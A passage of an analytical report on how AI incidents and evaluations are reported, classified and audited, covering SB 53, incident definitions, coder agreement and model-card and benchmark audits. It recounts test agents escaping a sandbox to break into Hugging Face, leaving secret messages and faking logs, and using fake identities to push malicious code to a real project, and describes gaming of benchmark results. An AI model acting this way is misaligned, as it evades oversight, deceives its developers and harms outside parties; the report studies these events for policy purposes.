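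A company's choice of which takeovers to report could change its rank. If two companies each drive 10,000 miles and each has 20 driver takeovers, one that reports all 20 scores 500 miles per disengagement, while one that reports only the four it considers necessary for safety scores 2,500. The second company appears five times as good, though the cars may have driven identically.

Companies could also improve the figure by changing how they tested. A company could test on quiet suburban streets, which produce fewer takeovers than a busy city centre, or do its hardest testing in another state. It could even encourage drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous. The count should become less informative once a good score brings publicity and investors, in line with Goodhart's law.

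In 2025 the DMV proposed to replace the annual count with reports on specific failures of the driving system, and to collect data on events such as hard braking and vehicles that stop and block the road. Hard braking suits a fixed field better, because a sensor can record it whenever the force passes a set level. The company would have less room for interpretation, although it could still choose to drive on easy roads.

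### Frontier models: no public filings yet

No incident report filed under California's SB 53 is public, nor is the number filed. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, collects the reports through a web page that gives no figures. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

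The silence may be partly because very few events qualify. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, summarises reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. For property damage, that threshold is a million times the $1,000 in NHTSA's order.

The first prominent incident to test the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that connected their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's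 AI Law* reports that Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to its own testing.

A Cal OES official told the hearing that the case "did not meet the threshold" for a report, but the legal position is less clear. SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident, and LawAI concludes that three of them did not apply. The fourth, which the Assembly's summary leaves out, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the breach may have met some of these conditions but doubts that it met them all.

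The fourth category also applies only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and deceiving OpenAI was not obviously part of it. The question became more pressing in late August, after the hearing, when the research organisation METR reported that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Under the law, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe was "materially increased".

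Other incidents from 2026 also fell outside the law. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases, apparently unnoticed until then, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. An Anthropic manager described the search at the same hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). As with carmakers, the number of incidents a developer can report depends on how closely it monitors its own systems, so a developer with no reports may be careful or may simply not be monitoring closely enough.

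The companies disclosed most of these events voluntarily and decided how much to tell. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the breach. A regulator would normally ask about both on its reporting form. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

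It is also unclear whether developers publish all the documents they are required to. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Outsiders could spot this gap because they knew which documents to look for, but nobody outside the company and Cal OES can notice a missing incident report in the same way.

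The first official information should come from Cal OES's annual report, due on 1 January 2027. The state register's entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* (California Agency Reports), lists no earlier report. The annual report will go to the legislature and the governor and cover incidents that the office has "reviewed", so it might omit filings still awaiting review.

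The law bars trade secrets and security-sensitive details from that report, a much broader restriction than the confidentiality NHTSA allows for three fields. California also has a better reason for its restriction, since details of a new attack could help others repeat it. A table counting the reports received in each of the four categories would reveal no such details. Even a table of zeros would be useful, because it would show lawmakers that the thresholds had produced no reports in a year with several serious incidents. Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

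No filings under the EU code of practice seem to be public either, although the template is. The code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the Hugging Face case better than anything in California's law. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, and those authorities may have included the AI Office.

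## Do coders agree? Disputes over what counts as an incident and how to classify it

People also disagree about how to classify cases other than the Hugging Face break-in. Organisations that collect AI incidents define "incident" differently, and two people using the same definition may still classify a case differently. A table of equivalents can help with the differences between definitions, but only having several people code the same cases can show whether they apply a definition consistently.

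### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
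- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to any of these.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most near misses are hazards in the OECD's terms, but a hazard can also be an ongoing condition, such as a flaw in a hospital's diagnostic software that has not yet affected a patient. The ISO working draft counts near misses as incidents. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* does too, defining incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm".

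Older safety fields have not settled what a near miss is. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, drew on healthcare professionals, regulators and people from other industries with strong safety records, and found no clear agreement on how to define a near miss or what its features are. Most hospitals would probably call it a near miss if a nurse noticed a wrong dose at the bedside, but some would not count it if the pharmacy's software had rejected the same prescription earlier, because the safeguards had worked.

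The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, argues that some anomalies and near misses will not meet the threshold for a formal report and are better suited to voluntary channels. This is compatible with the ISO draft, which leaves others to set reporting thresholds. An authority could define near misses as incidents and still require reports of only some of them.

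The EU's "serious incident" is much narrower, because it must have led to one of the serious harms listed in the AI Act. According to Axios, members of SAFE, the draft exchange for AI security incidents, would instead report an AI system that accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. The duty to report would not depend on harm or intent, and believing that the environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it".

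*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares two public archives' definitions of an incident with an earlier version of the OECD's. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies, defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis.

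### One test event under six definitions

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had a "limited real-world effect".

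| Definition | What decides the matter | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Whether harm followed, or plausibly could have | Hazard |
| ISO draft | Whether harm followed or could have | Incident |
| EU serious incident | Whether a listed harm followed | Not a serious incident |
| SAFE draft | Whether the system crossed an authorised boundary | Reportable, as an incident or a near miss |
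| AI Incident Database | Whether anyone alleges harm or near harm | Incident |
| AIAAIC | Whether a public event amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Unclear, and nothing to record until AISI disclosed it |

Coders could dispute some of these answers. The maintainer spent time on a fraudulent request, and the agent sent deceptive messages to other people too. Few coders would class either as harm to health or property, but one who did would record an OECD incident. A coder who chose "hazard" would have to decide whether it was a serious one. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) defines a serious hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. To apply this definition, a coder would need to know who used the software and how soon somebody would have noticed the malicious code.

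Coders could also disagree about how to apply SAFE's test. Anyone may propose a change to a public software project, so the agent did not have to break in to submit its code. One coder might call the attempt a near miss because the exploit failed, while another might call it unauthorised access because GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, but coders would not have to settle this, because it would not affect the duty to report under SAFE's draft rules.

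The EU's answer is the clearest, but software could still misapply its terms. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) called the event "a serious incident" in the ordinary sense of the phrase, while stating that it had caused no real-world harm. Software that filled in an EU severity field by searching for those words would misclassify the event.

### How to measure agreement

Researchers who test a taxonomy usually have two or more people code the same cases independently, then compare the results. Suppose that two coders sort 100 cases into incidents and hazards:

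| | B: incident | B: hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: incident** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **A: hazard** | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| **Total** | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 cases, but they would have agreed on many of these by luck. Each coder calls 55% of the cases incidents. If both had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of inter-rater agreement for two coders, corrects for this:

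```
observed agreement = (40 + 30) / 100             = 0.70
chance agreement   = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45   = 0.505
kappa              = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.39
```

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. These two coders achieved 39% of the possible improvement over chance, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb, one step below "moderate".

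Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories such as serious incidents. Suppose two coders classify 100 cases. They agree that 90 are not serious and 2 are, and disagree on the other 8, with each coder calling 4 of those serious. They agree on 92% of the cases, but kappa is only 0.29, because two coders who each call 6 of the 100 cases serious would agree on about 89% by chance. A database could accurately report 92% agreement and still have an unreliable count of serious incidents.

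### How disagreement creates a false trend

In the first example each coder finds 55 incidents, so a database that replaced coder A with coder B would report the same total, but its breakdown by type could change. If the 15 cases that only A calls incidents are deepfake scams, and the 15 that only B calls incidents are failed hacking attempts, the change of coder would look like a fall in fraud and a rise in hacking.

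Disagreement also changes the total when it runs mostly in one direction. Suppose the coders still agree on 40 incidents and 30 hazards, but A calls the other 30 cases incidents and B calls them all hazards. A now counts 70 incidents and B counts 40. If B codes the cases for 2026 and A codes an identical set for 2027, the database will show a 75% rise in incidents caused only by the change of coder.

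Kappa does not detect this. It is 0.44 for the lopsided pair, slightly higher than before. A database should therefore publish how often each coder uses each category, as well as kappa. When its staff or definitions change, it could have the old and new coders classify the same sample of cases to show how much of any trend comes from the change.

The OECD's monitor could produce false trends in several ways. In November 2024 it began using a new method based on language models to classify news events. The OECD is reclassifying older records with the same method, and until it finishes, a jump around that date may reflect the change in method. If articles about one event fall into different categories, the monitor uses the most common one, so it records an incident covered by three articles as a hazard if two of them fit that label better. Articles that appear more than four days after an event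 are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event, which would inflate the totals for long-running stories. The OECD also gives two figures for the monitor's output on the same page, around 10 incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30.

### What coding by people involves

Software security has scored the severity of flaws for much longer than anyone has scored AI incidents. In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A fixed formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. For a flaw that lets a remote attacker take full control of a system without a password, one answer changes the result like this:

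| Must a user do something for the attack to work? | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No | 9.8 | Critical |
| Yes | 8.8 | High |

Two analysts who agree on seven of the eight answers can put the same flaw in different classes. They might well disagree on whether an attack requires a user to act if it works when a user opens a file, but some email programs open a preview of the file automatically.

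The arithmetic shows how much such a disagreement matters, but not how often it happens. Analysts normally publish their eight answers along with the score, so a reader can find exactly where two analysts differ. The severity field in the OECD's incident format holds only the final label, so if one coder chose "incident" and another chose "serious incident", the field would not show why. A form with separate fields for how many people were harmed, how badly, and whether they recovered would be easier to check.

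Agarwal and Nene looked at six entries from 2024 in the AIAAIC repository and doubted whether three were AI incidents. Two concerned the use of other people's images and videos to train models. The third was about scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions, which Agarwal and Nene considered a failure of ethics and screening. The OECD's current definition expressly includes breaches of intellectual property law, so the two training cases would qualify if the companies broke such a law, but a coder can hardly know whether they did before a court rules. Agarwal and Nene did not question an entry about ChatGPT producing gibberish, although it is unclear whom that harmed.

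Agarwal and Nene also argue that people classify incidents differently depending on their experience, abilities and understanding. This is plausible, and the two teams that audited US medical device reports described the category "death" differently. But Agarwal and Nene did not have independent coders classify the same cases, so their paper cannot show how large the differences are.

The AI Incident Database has the longest experience with hard cases. Anyone may submit a report, and people review each one before it appears. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a slide presentation by the database's founder, describes the first 6,173 reports as "6,173 debates." The phrase is figurative and doesn't measure how often editors disagreed, but the slides explain one early debate, over what to call the cases. "Accidents" and "failures" would have left out intended harm. "Vulnerabilities"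 and "hazards" are not events, and "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific. "Incident" was broad enough to cover everything, which is probably one reason people still dispute its limits.

After eight years, the editors still constantly refine their criteria for accepting cases, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). This may improve the archive, but it complicates comparisons over time because editors might now accept a case they would have rejected in 2019.

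Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024. A small group may be consistent about what it considers worth submitting, which helps when tracking trends, but that doesn't show that a regulator's staff or a developer's lawyers would make the same choices.

### Safety or security?

While preparing its specification, ETSI found that the needs of safety specialists differ fundamentally from those of security specialists. It also identified three groups of users: independent collectors of incidents, government repositories, and companies that deal with weaknesses in their own products.

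*When it comes to AI incidents* separates the two fields by intent. A UK traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person received a fine. The post classes this as accidental. In a Chinese fraud, criminals used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition. The post classes this as a security incident because an attacker caused it. *Position* (2024), a related paper, argues that AI security also differs fundamentally from ordinary cybersecurity, and proposes an independent body to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents and give guidance.

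The UK test event does not fit this division. According to the post, all security incidents are harm events, but AISI declared a security incident and found no evidence of harm. No person set out to attack the software project, either. McGregor's slides instead use three groups: security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which somebody intends harm; and accidents, failures and other unintentional harm. The first two do not apply, because the AI system was the attacker and the staff who ran it intended no harm to outsiders. The third fits poorly, because the attempt to plant malicious code was deliberate.

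Misuse is also hard to classify. McGregor treats it as a security incident if the model was not supposed to fulfil the request. If the fraudsters in the Brad Pitt romance scam made their images with an online service that was meant to refuse such requests, the case would be a security incident for that service. If they used a downloadable model without safeguards, it would only be misuse. The victim, who might well file the report, would have no way of knowing which it was.

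Companies also have a legal reason to care about the label, because a written record of harm can help someone sue them. McGregor considers this risk the main reason the organisations with the best information share so little of it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the result. Many companies do keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

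McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them as such, and extend collection to other incidents later. Security agencies already have ways to gather this data, and companies resist this collection less. He hopes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, will follow this order, since it would define a wide range of incident terms and create a path to federal reporting.

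His advice is realistic about politics, but a system that began with security would not count the SiftHire case or anything like it. Rejected applicants are also less able than a hacked company to discover what happened to them. If governments do begin with security, they should at least let reporters change the label later. A reporter often cannot tell at first whether an accident has exposed a weakness that attackers could use, so *When it comes to AI incidents* recommends a clear route from one type of report to the other.

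### Harm or cause?

Harm is often visible before anyone understands its cause. A patient knows that she received the wrong treatment, but only the developer may be able to discover that a data update was responsible. Counts of harm help a regulator set priorities but give little guidance on how to prevent a repeat. Counts of causes would be more useful for prevention, if coders identified the causes correctly. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, warns that it is hard to work out causes from what an AI system visibly does, and that failures can enter at many points, including when developers retrain a model.

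AISI had full access to its own logs and still could not name a single cause. Its first report listed several:

- The agent kept pursuing a difficult goal by any route it could find.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope.
- The agent had open internet access, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the tests live.
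- Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone.

A coder with one field for the cause could justify "model behaviour", "human error" or "inadequate monitoring". The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In October AISI published a further analysis of how alignment failures, meaning failures to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed. A cause code entered in August might well have needed revision by then.

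This favours coding the harm in the first report and one or more causes later. The AI Incident Database separates harm and cause in a similar way. It has applied a CSET taxonomy that focuses on harm and another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, that covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure. The second has separate fields for known and potential failures, so a coder need not present a guess as a finding. Turri notes that aviation reports cover the full timeline of a flight, from loading to disembarkation. A similar timeline in AI reports would let later investigators reconsider the cause without relying on the original classification.

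### One event or nineteen?

AISI ran its challenge 122 times on seven models, and several different totals are defensible:

| What is counted | Total | What the total is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that went wrong | 1 | Counting failures of oversight |
| Models involved | 2 | Deciding which developers to inform |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 | Estimating how often agents behave this way |
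| Distinct actions | 19 | Finding everyone affected |

AISI counts the 19 actions as one incident. It states that they "were not separate incidents", because most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. Another organisation could group the actions differently and reach a different count, as with the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted by mistake.

The number of runs involving unsanctioned action is the most informative figure, because AISI also gives the total number of runs. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol involved such action, or about 3%. The other nine must have been among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The runs were not fully independent, however, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI also cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

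A form could record all four totals under one incident identifier. Analysts could then choose the unit that suits their question, and nobody could make a developer look better or worse just by splitting or merging reports.

Some harms have no separate events to count. If a chatbot makes many users slightly more anxious, perhaps no single conversation would qualify as an incident under any of the six definitions. Incident forms, with their start dates and lists of victims, are unsuited to such harms. Regular measurements of users' wellbeing, with an agreed level that triggers action, would be more likely to detect them.

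### One taxonomy or several?

MIT found that systems for reporting AI flaws use different taxonomies. Incident archives differ even in their basic fields. Agarwal and Nene compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and found only six shared fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. The database had no field for country or sector, and the repository did not record harmed parties in the way the database did. Agarwal and Nene recommend a standard taxonomy of incidents and harms, and regular audits to find misclassified cases.

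McGregor doubts that any single database can cover AI, because people can use or misuse it for almost anything. He prefers many databases that serve different purposes and share data. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* takes a middle position, proposing common definitions but letting each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address.

Several taxonomies can coexist on one record, as they do in the AI Incident Database, if the record keeps its identifier and original description. A discrimination lawyer and a software engineer can then code the SiftHire case for their own purposes without overwriting each other's work. However, every taxonomy needs its own instructions, trained coders and test of agreement. Advocates could also pick whichever taxonomy shows the trend they prefer.

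Much of this coding might be unnecessary if reports recorded the underlying facts in separate fields. The OECD, ISO, EU and SAFE definitions depend mainly on whether harm followed, what kind and how serious it was, whether harm could plausibly have followed, and whether the system went beyond what its operator or a third party had authorised. Once a report records these facts, software can assign a provisional label under each definition and update the labels if a definition changes.

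Coders would still disagree about some of the answers, most of all about plausible harm. Database editors could measure kappa for each question and write worked examples for the questions that score low. The UK test event would be a good example for plausible harm, because the malicious code was a real attempt to compromise software in public use, and a careful maintainer stopped it.

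## What audits of published AI documentation find

Checking whether a document states a fact is easier than classifying an incident, so researchers have audited many model cards, company disclosures and test results. Their audits show what developers leave out when they aren't required to disclose it, and how comparable test scores could become with fuller records.

### Model cards: more about training than about limits

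*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of model cards. It covers 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, so it is now mainly a historical baseline. About 43% of the site's models had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The audit used an automated keyword search to identify which of the usual sections each card had.

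| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to explain how they trained a model than where it fails. Popular models had better model cards, but even among the top 100, fewer than half had a section on evaluation or on limitations.

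In a topic analysis, only 26.9% of evaluation sections mentioned results. Those sections came from about 4% of all model cards. The analysis worked sentence by sentence, so it may have missed scores in tables.

Only 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact. Automated model-building tools wrote 542 of these sections, so the developers didn't have to. This supports the case for copying test settings from logs.

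Later audits are much smaller. Mehraj and colleagues read 90 popular cards from four repositories in April 2025. Of these, 85 gave basic details of the model and 69 covered intended use, but only 39 described the training data, 38 the limitations and 36 the model's performance. Just 15 mentioned possible misuse. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards covered evaluation metrics, while only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model gives its answers.

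Differences in how the three audits selected and examined cards probably explain most of the apparent rise in coverage of evaluation, from 15% to 40% to over 90% in three years. The oldest audit searched for keywords in every card on one site, including those of obscure models. Mehraj and colleagues chose popular models and read the cards manually. Their results varied considerably by repository, with thorough cards from Nvidia and very thin ones on Kaggle. If the cards had shared a schema, a program could have counted the same fields in the same way each year.

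### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit of AI companies is an annual index of how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

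Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4%. The initial scores averaged about 31 points, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.75 if both scorers awarded points at that rate. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by 9.7 points on average.

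The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. This range suggests that companies can disclose most of what the index covers if they choose to, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may face more demand for documentation.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The sharp drop in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the indicators, since 55 of the 100 were new that year and only nine were unchanged. Some of the revised indicators are also stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but it must now list those it specifically trained the model to have.

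Fewer companies cooperated, too. In 2024 all 14 companies in the index submitted reports, which contained previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. Mistral did not submit one in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, perhaps partly because the report was missing. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it submitted a report.

Disclosure certainly declined in at least one case, since AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers could measure the wider trend by publishing separate averages for the nine unchanged indicators or by scoring the 2024 reports again under the new rules.

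The 2025 results are more useful as a snapshot, especially of how companies report tests:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, by the time of release | 12 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the risk tests | 1 |

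### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit individual test results. In June 2026 their collection held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each of the main findings has a different denominator:

| Finding | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one setting needed for a rerun is missing | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698 (96.5%) |
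| Completeness of benchmark documentation | 635 benchmarks, with 28 fields each | Median of 10.7% |
| More than one party reports a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 1.8%, or about 900 |
| Scores differ by more than the threshold | 181 groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric | 94 (51.9%) |

For most tests, the audit checked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of AI agents also needed entries for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, but none had entries for the plan or the limits. These requirements are minimal, since a result can meet them without listing the random seed or the hardware, and an exact rerun may need both.

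In other ways the 96.5% may overstate the problem. A perplexity score needs neither setting, because the model generates no text. Volunteers who copied scores may also have left out settings that developers had published, which could affect the comparison between developers and outsiders. Among 180 pairs that both had reported, the developers' results included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' results included 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers document their tests less well, which is plausible, but confirming it would require checking the original reports.

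The median completeness of benchmark documentation is equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Completeness mostly reflects whether a benchmark has a card in Auto-BenchmarkCards, a separate project that uses a language model to write summaries from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks on which organisations had tested GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for the others. A benchmark with a detailed paper but no card would therefore look almost undocumented.

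Reuel and colleagues also warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. Completeness measures only whether the fields have content, so a badly designed test could score 100%.

The threshold for diverging scores is 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 2% and 6% would not trigger a warning, although the second is three times the first. Scores of 95% and 99% would not trigger one either, although the first model makes five times as many mistakes as the second.

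The audit also gives a much lower divergence figure, 7.2%, calculated over all of the roughly 900 pairs that more than one party had reported. Many of these pairs presumably had no comparable scores because the organisations used different metrics. The 51.9% is a better guide to how often scores diverge when two organisations report the same thing, but it is little guide to the other results. Popular tests dominate the overlap, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, apparently accounts for nearly a fifth of the pairs.

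Some of the 94 disagreements may also be false, because software has to recognise when two names refer to the same test. In a sample of 200 benchmark names, it was right 77.4% of the time. It did better on metrics (86.7%) and models (98.3%). For example, Llama 3.2 has two reported scores on MMLU-Pro, 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

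The collection consists of converted harness logs, scores that software copied from leaderboards, and direct contributions, so it isn't a random sample of AI testing. It over-represents English-language tests and the largest models, and it lacks any result that nobody contributed.

### Every Eval Ever: missing settings and a rerun

Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, so audits of the two databases are not independent evidence. But Batzner and colleagues counted the gaps differently, by calculating how often each of the 31 reporting formats in the database supplied a field and then averaging the 31 rates. Every format supplied the model's name. Averaged across formats, 77% of results had an identifier for the metric, 27% named the service that ran the model, 23% gave the temperature, and 3% gave the model's size.

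The picture is much worse when every result counts equally, because a few large sources can outweigh many small ones. The service is then known for only 2% of results. If one leaderboard contributed 9,800 results without a temperature and a small project contributed 200 with one, only 2% of the results would include the temperature, but the average of the two sources would be 50%. A few large leaderboards could therefore close much of the gap by exporting more settings.

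LLaMA 65B has a published MMLU score of 63.7 from HELM and 48.8 from lm-eval-harness, so it can matter a lot when documentation omits the harness name. A harness can mark a multiple-choice question in several ways. It can have the model write a letter and check that letter, or it can calculate the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option and take the most probable one as the model's answer. If the right answer, B, is a long sentence and C is a short, common phrase, a model that would write "B" may still assign a higher probability to the text of C. A harness that compares full texts would then mark the question wrong.

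Suppose another model scores 55 on lm-eval-harness. A reader who has seen only LLaMA's 63.7 would think the other model is worse, although it beats LLaMA by six points on the same harness. Recording the harness would prevent that mistake, but it would not settle which score better reflects LLaMA's knowledge.

Even the same harness can give different results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. Most differences were small, apart from those on one benchmark where the questions were entirely different and in one run with empty answers. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest.

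Overall scores can hide such differences. If 40 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right, the two runs agree on 92% of the questions and have the same total score. Researchers need the stored answers to see this. Even with those answers, some small disagreements in the rerun remained unexplained. Batzner and colleagues note that researchers cannot always identify a cause from records that lack details of how the model ran.

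### Gaming that accurate records would not reveal

A company can mislead readers without entering a false value in any field, most simply by publishing only the tests that went well. The index offers some indirect evidence of selective reporting, since twelve companies published capability results and only four published risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, because high capability scores help to sell a product, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company. But some companies may never have run the risk tests, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

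Preregistration, which means publishing a test plan before seeing the results, would make such omissions visible. Evaluation Cards has a field for a preregistration link, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

A company can also test several variants of a model, or the same model with several prompts, and publish the best score. Suppose that ten variants are equally good, and that each has an 80% chance of answering any of 500 questions correctly. Luck alone will spread out their scores:

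```
typical spread of one score = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 points
average best score of ten   = 80 + 1.54 × 1.8    = 82.8
```

The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the company gains almost three points by reporting its best run, without improving the model. Every setting it reports for that run can still be correct.

Scores for real variants can differ by more than chance. Batzner and colleagues compared Claude Code, software that lets a model work as an agent, with a rival program. On one benchmark, accuracy with Claude Code was substantially higher for one version of Claude Opus and lower for another. A company that tried both programs could publish whichever result it preferred. Every Eval Ever's rule against overwriting records would not prevent this, because it protects only the runs that someone submits.

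Contaminated tests, whose questions were in the model's training data, are even harder to detect. The model may have memorized the answers. If 100 of 500 questions leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest, it will score 67%, seven points above its score on questions it has not seen. The record of the test would look the same as that of an uncontaminated test.

Reuel and colleagues plan to add structured fields for how a developer checked for contamination and who had access to the test questions. This information can now appear only in free text and does not count towards completeness. The new fields would at least show which developers had not checked. But none of the 13 companies in the index adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and its tests, and outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to verify what developers report.

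These audits show motive and opportunity more clearly than they show how often companies game their results. They do help to separate the problems that better records would solve from those that need an independent test:

| Problem | What readers learn from a full record of the published run | What an independent test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Two harnesses mark answers differently | The scores are not comparable | Scores for both models from one harness |
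| Two runs used different questions | The mismatch, if the record has question hashes | Scores on a single set of questions |
| A harness cut off the answers | The fault, if the record includes the answers | A corrected score |
| The company published the best of ten runs | Nothing | A fresh score, without the selection |
| The company left out tests with poor results | Nothing | Results on tests the company did not choose |
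| The model had seen the questions | Nothing | Results on new, unpublished questions |

According to Reuel and colleagues, developers are the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. Developers publish few safety results, which makes the low safety figure less reassuring. Outside testers depend on companies for access. Five of the 13 companies in the index say that they give researchers free credits to use their models, and five name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, though a tester that a company selects and pays is only partly independent.

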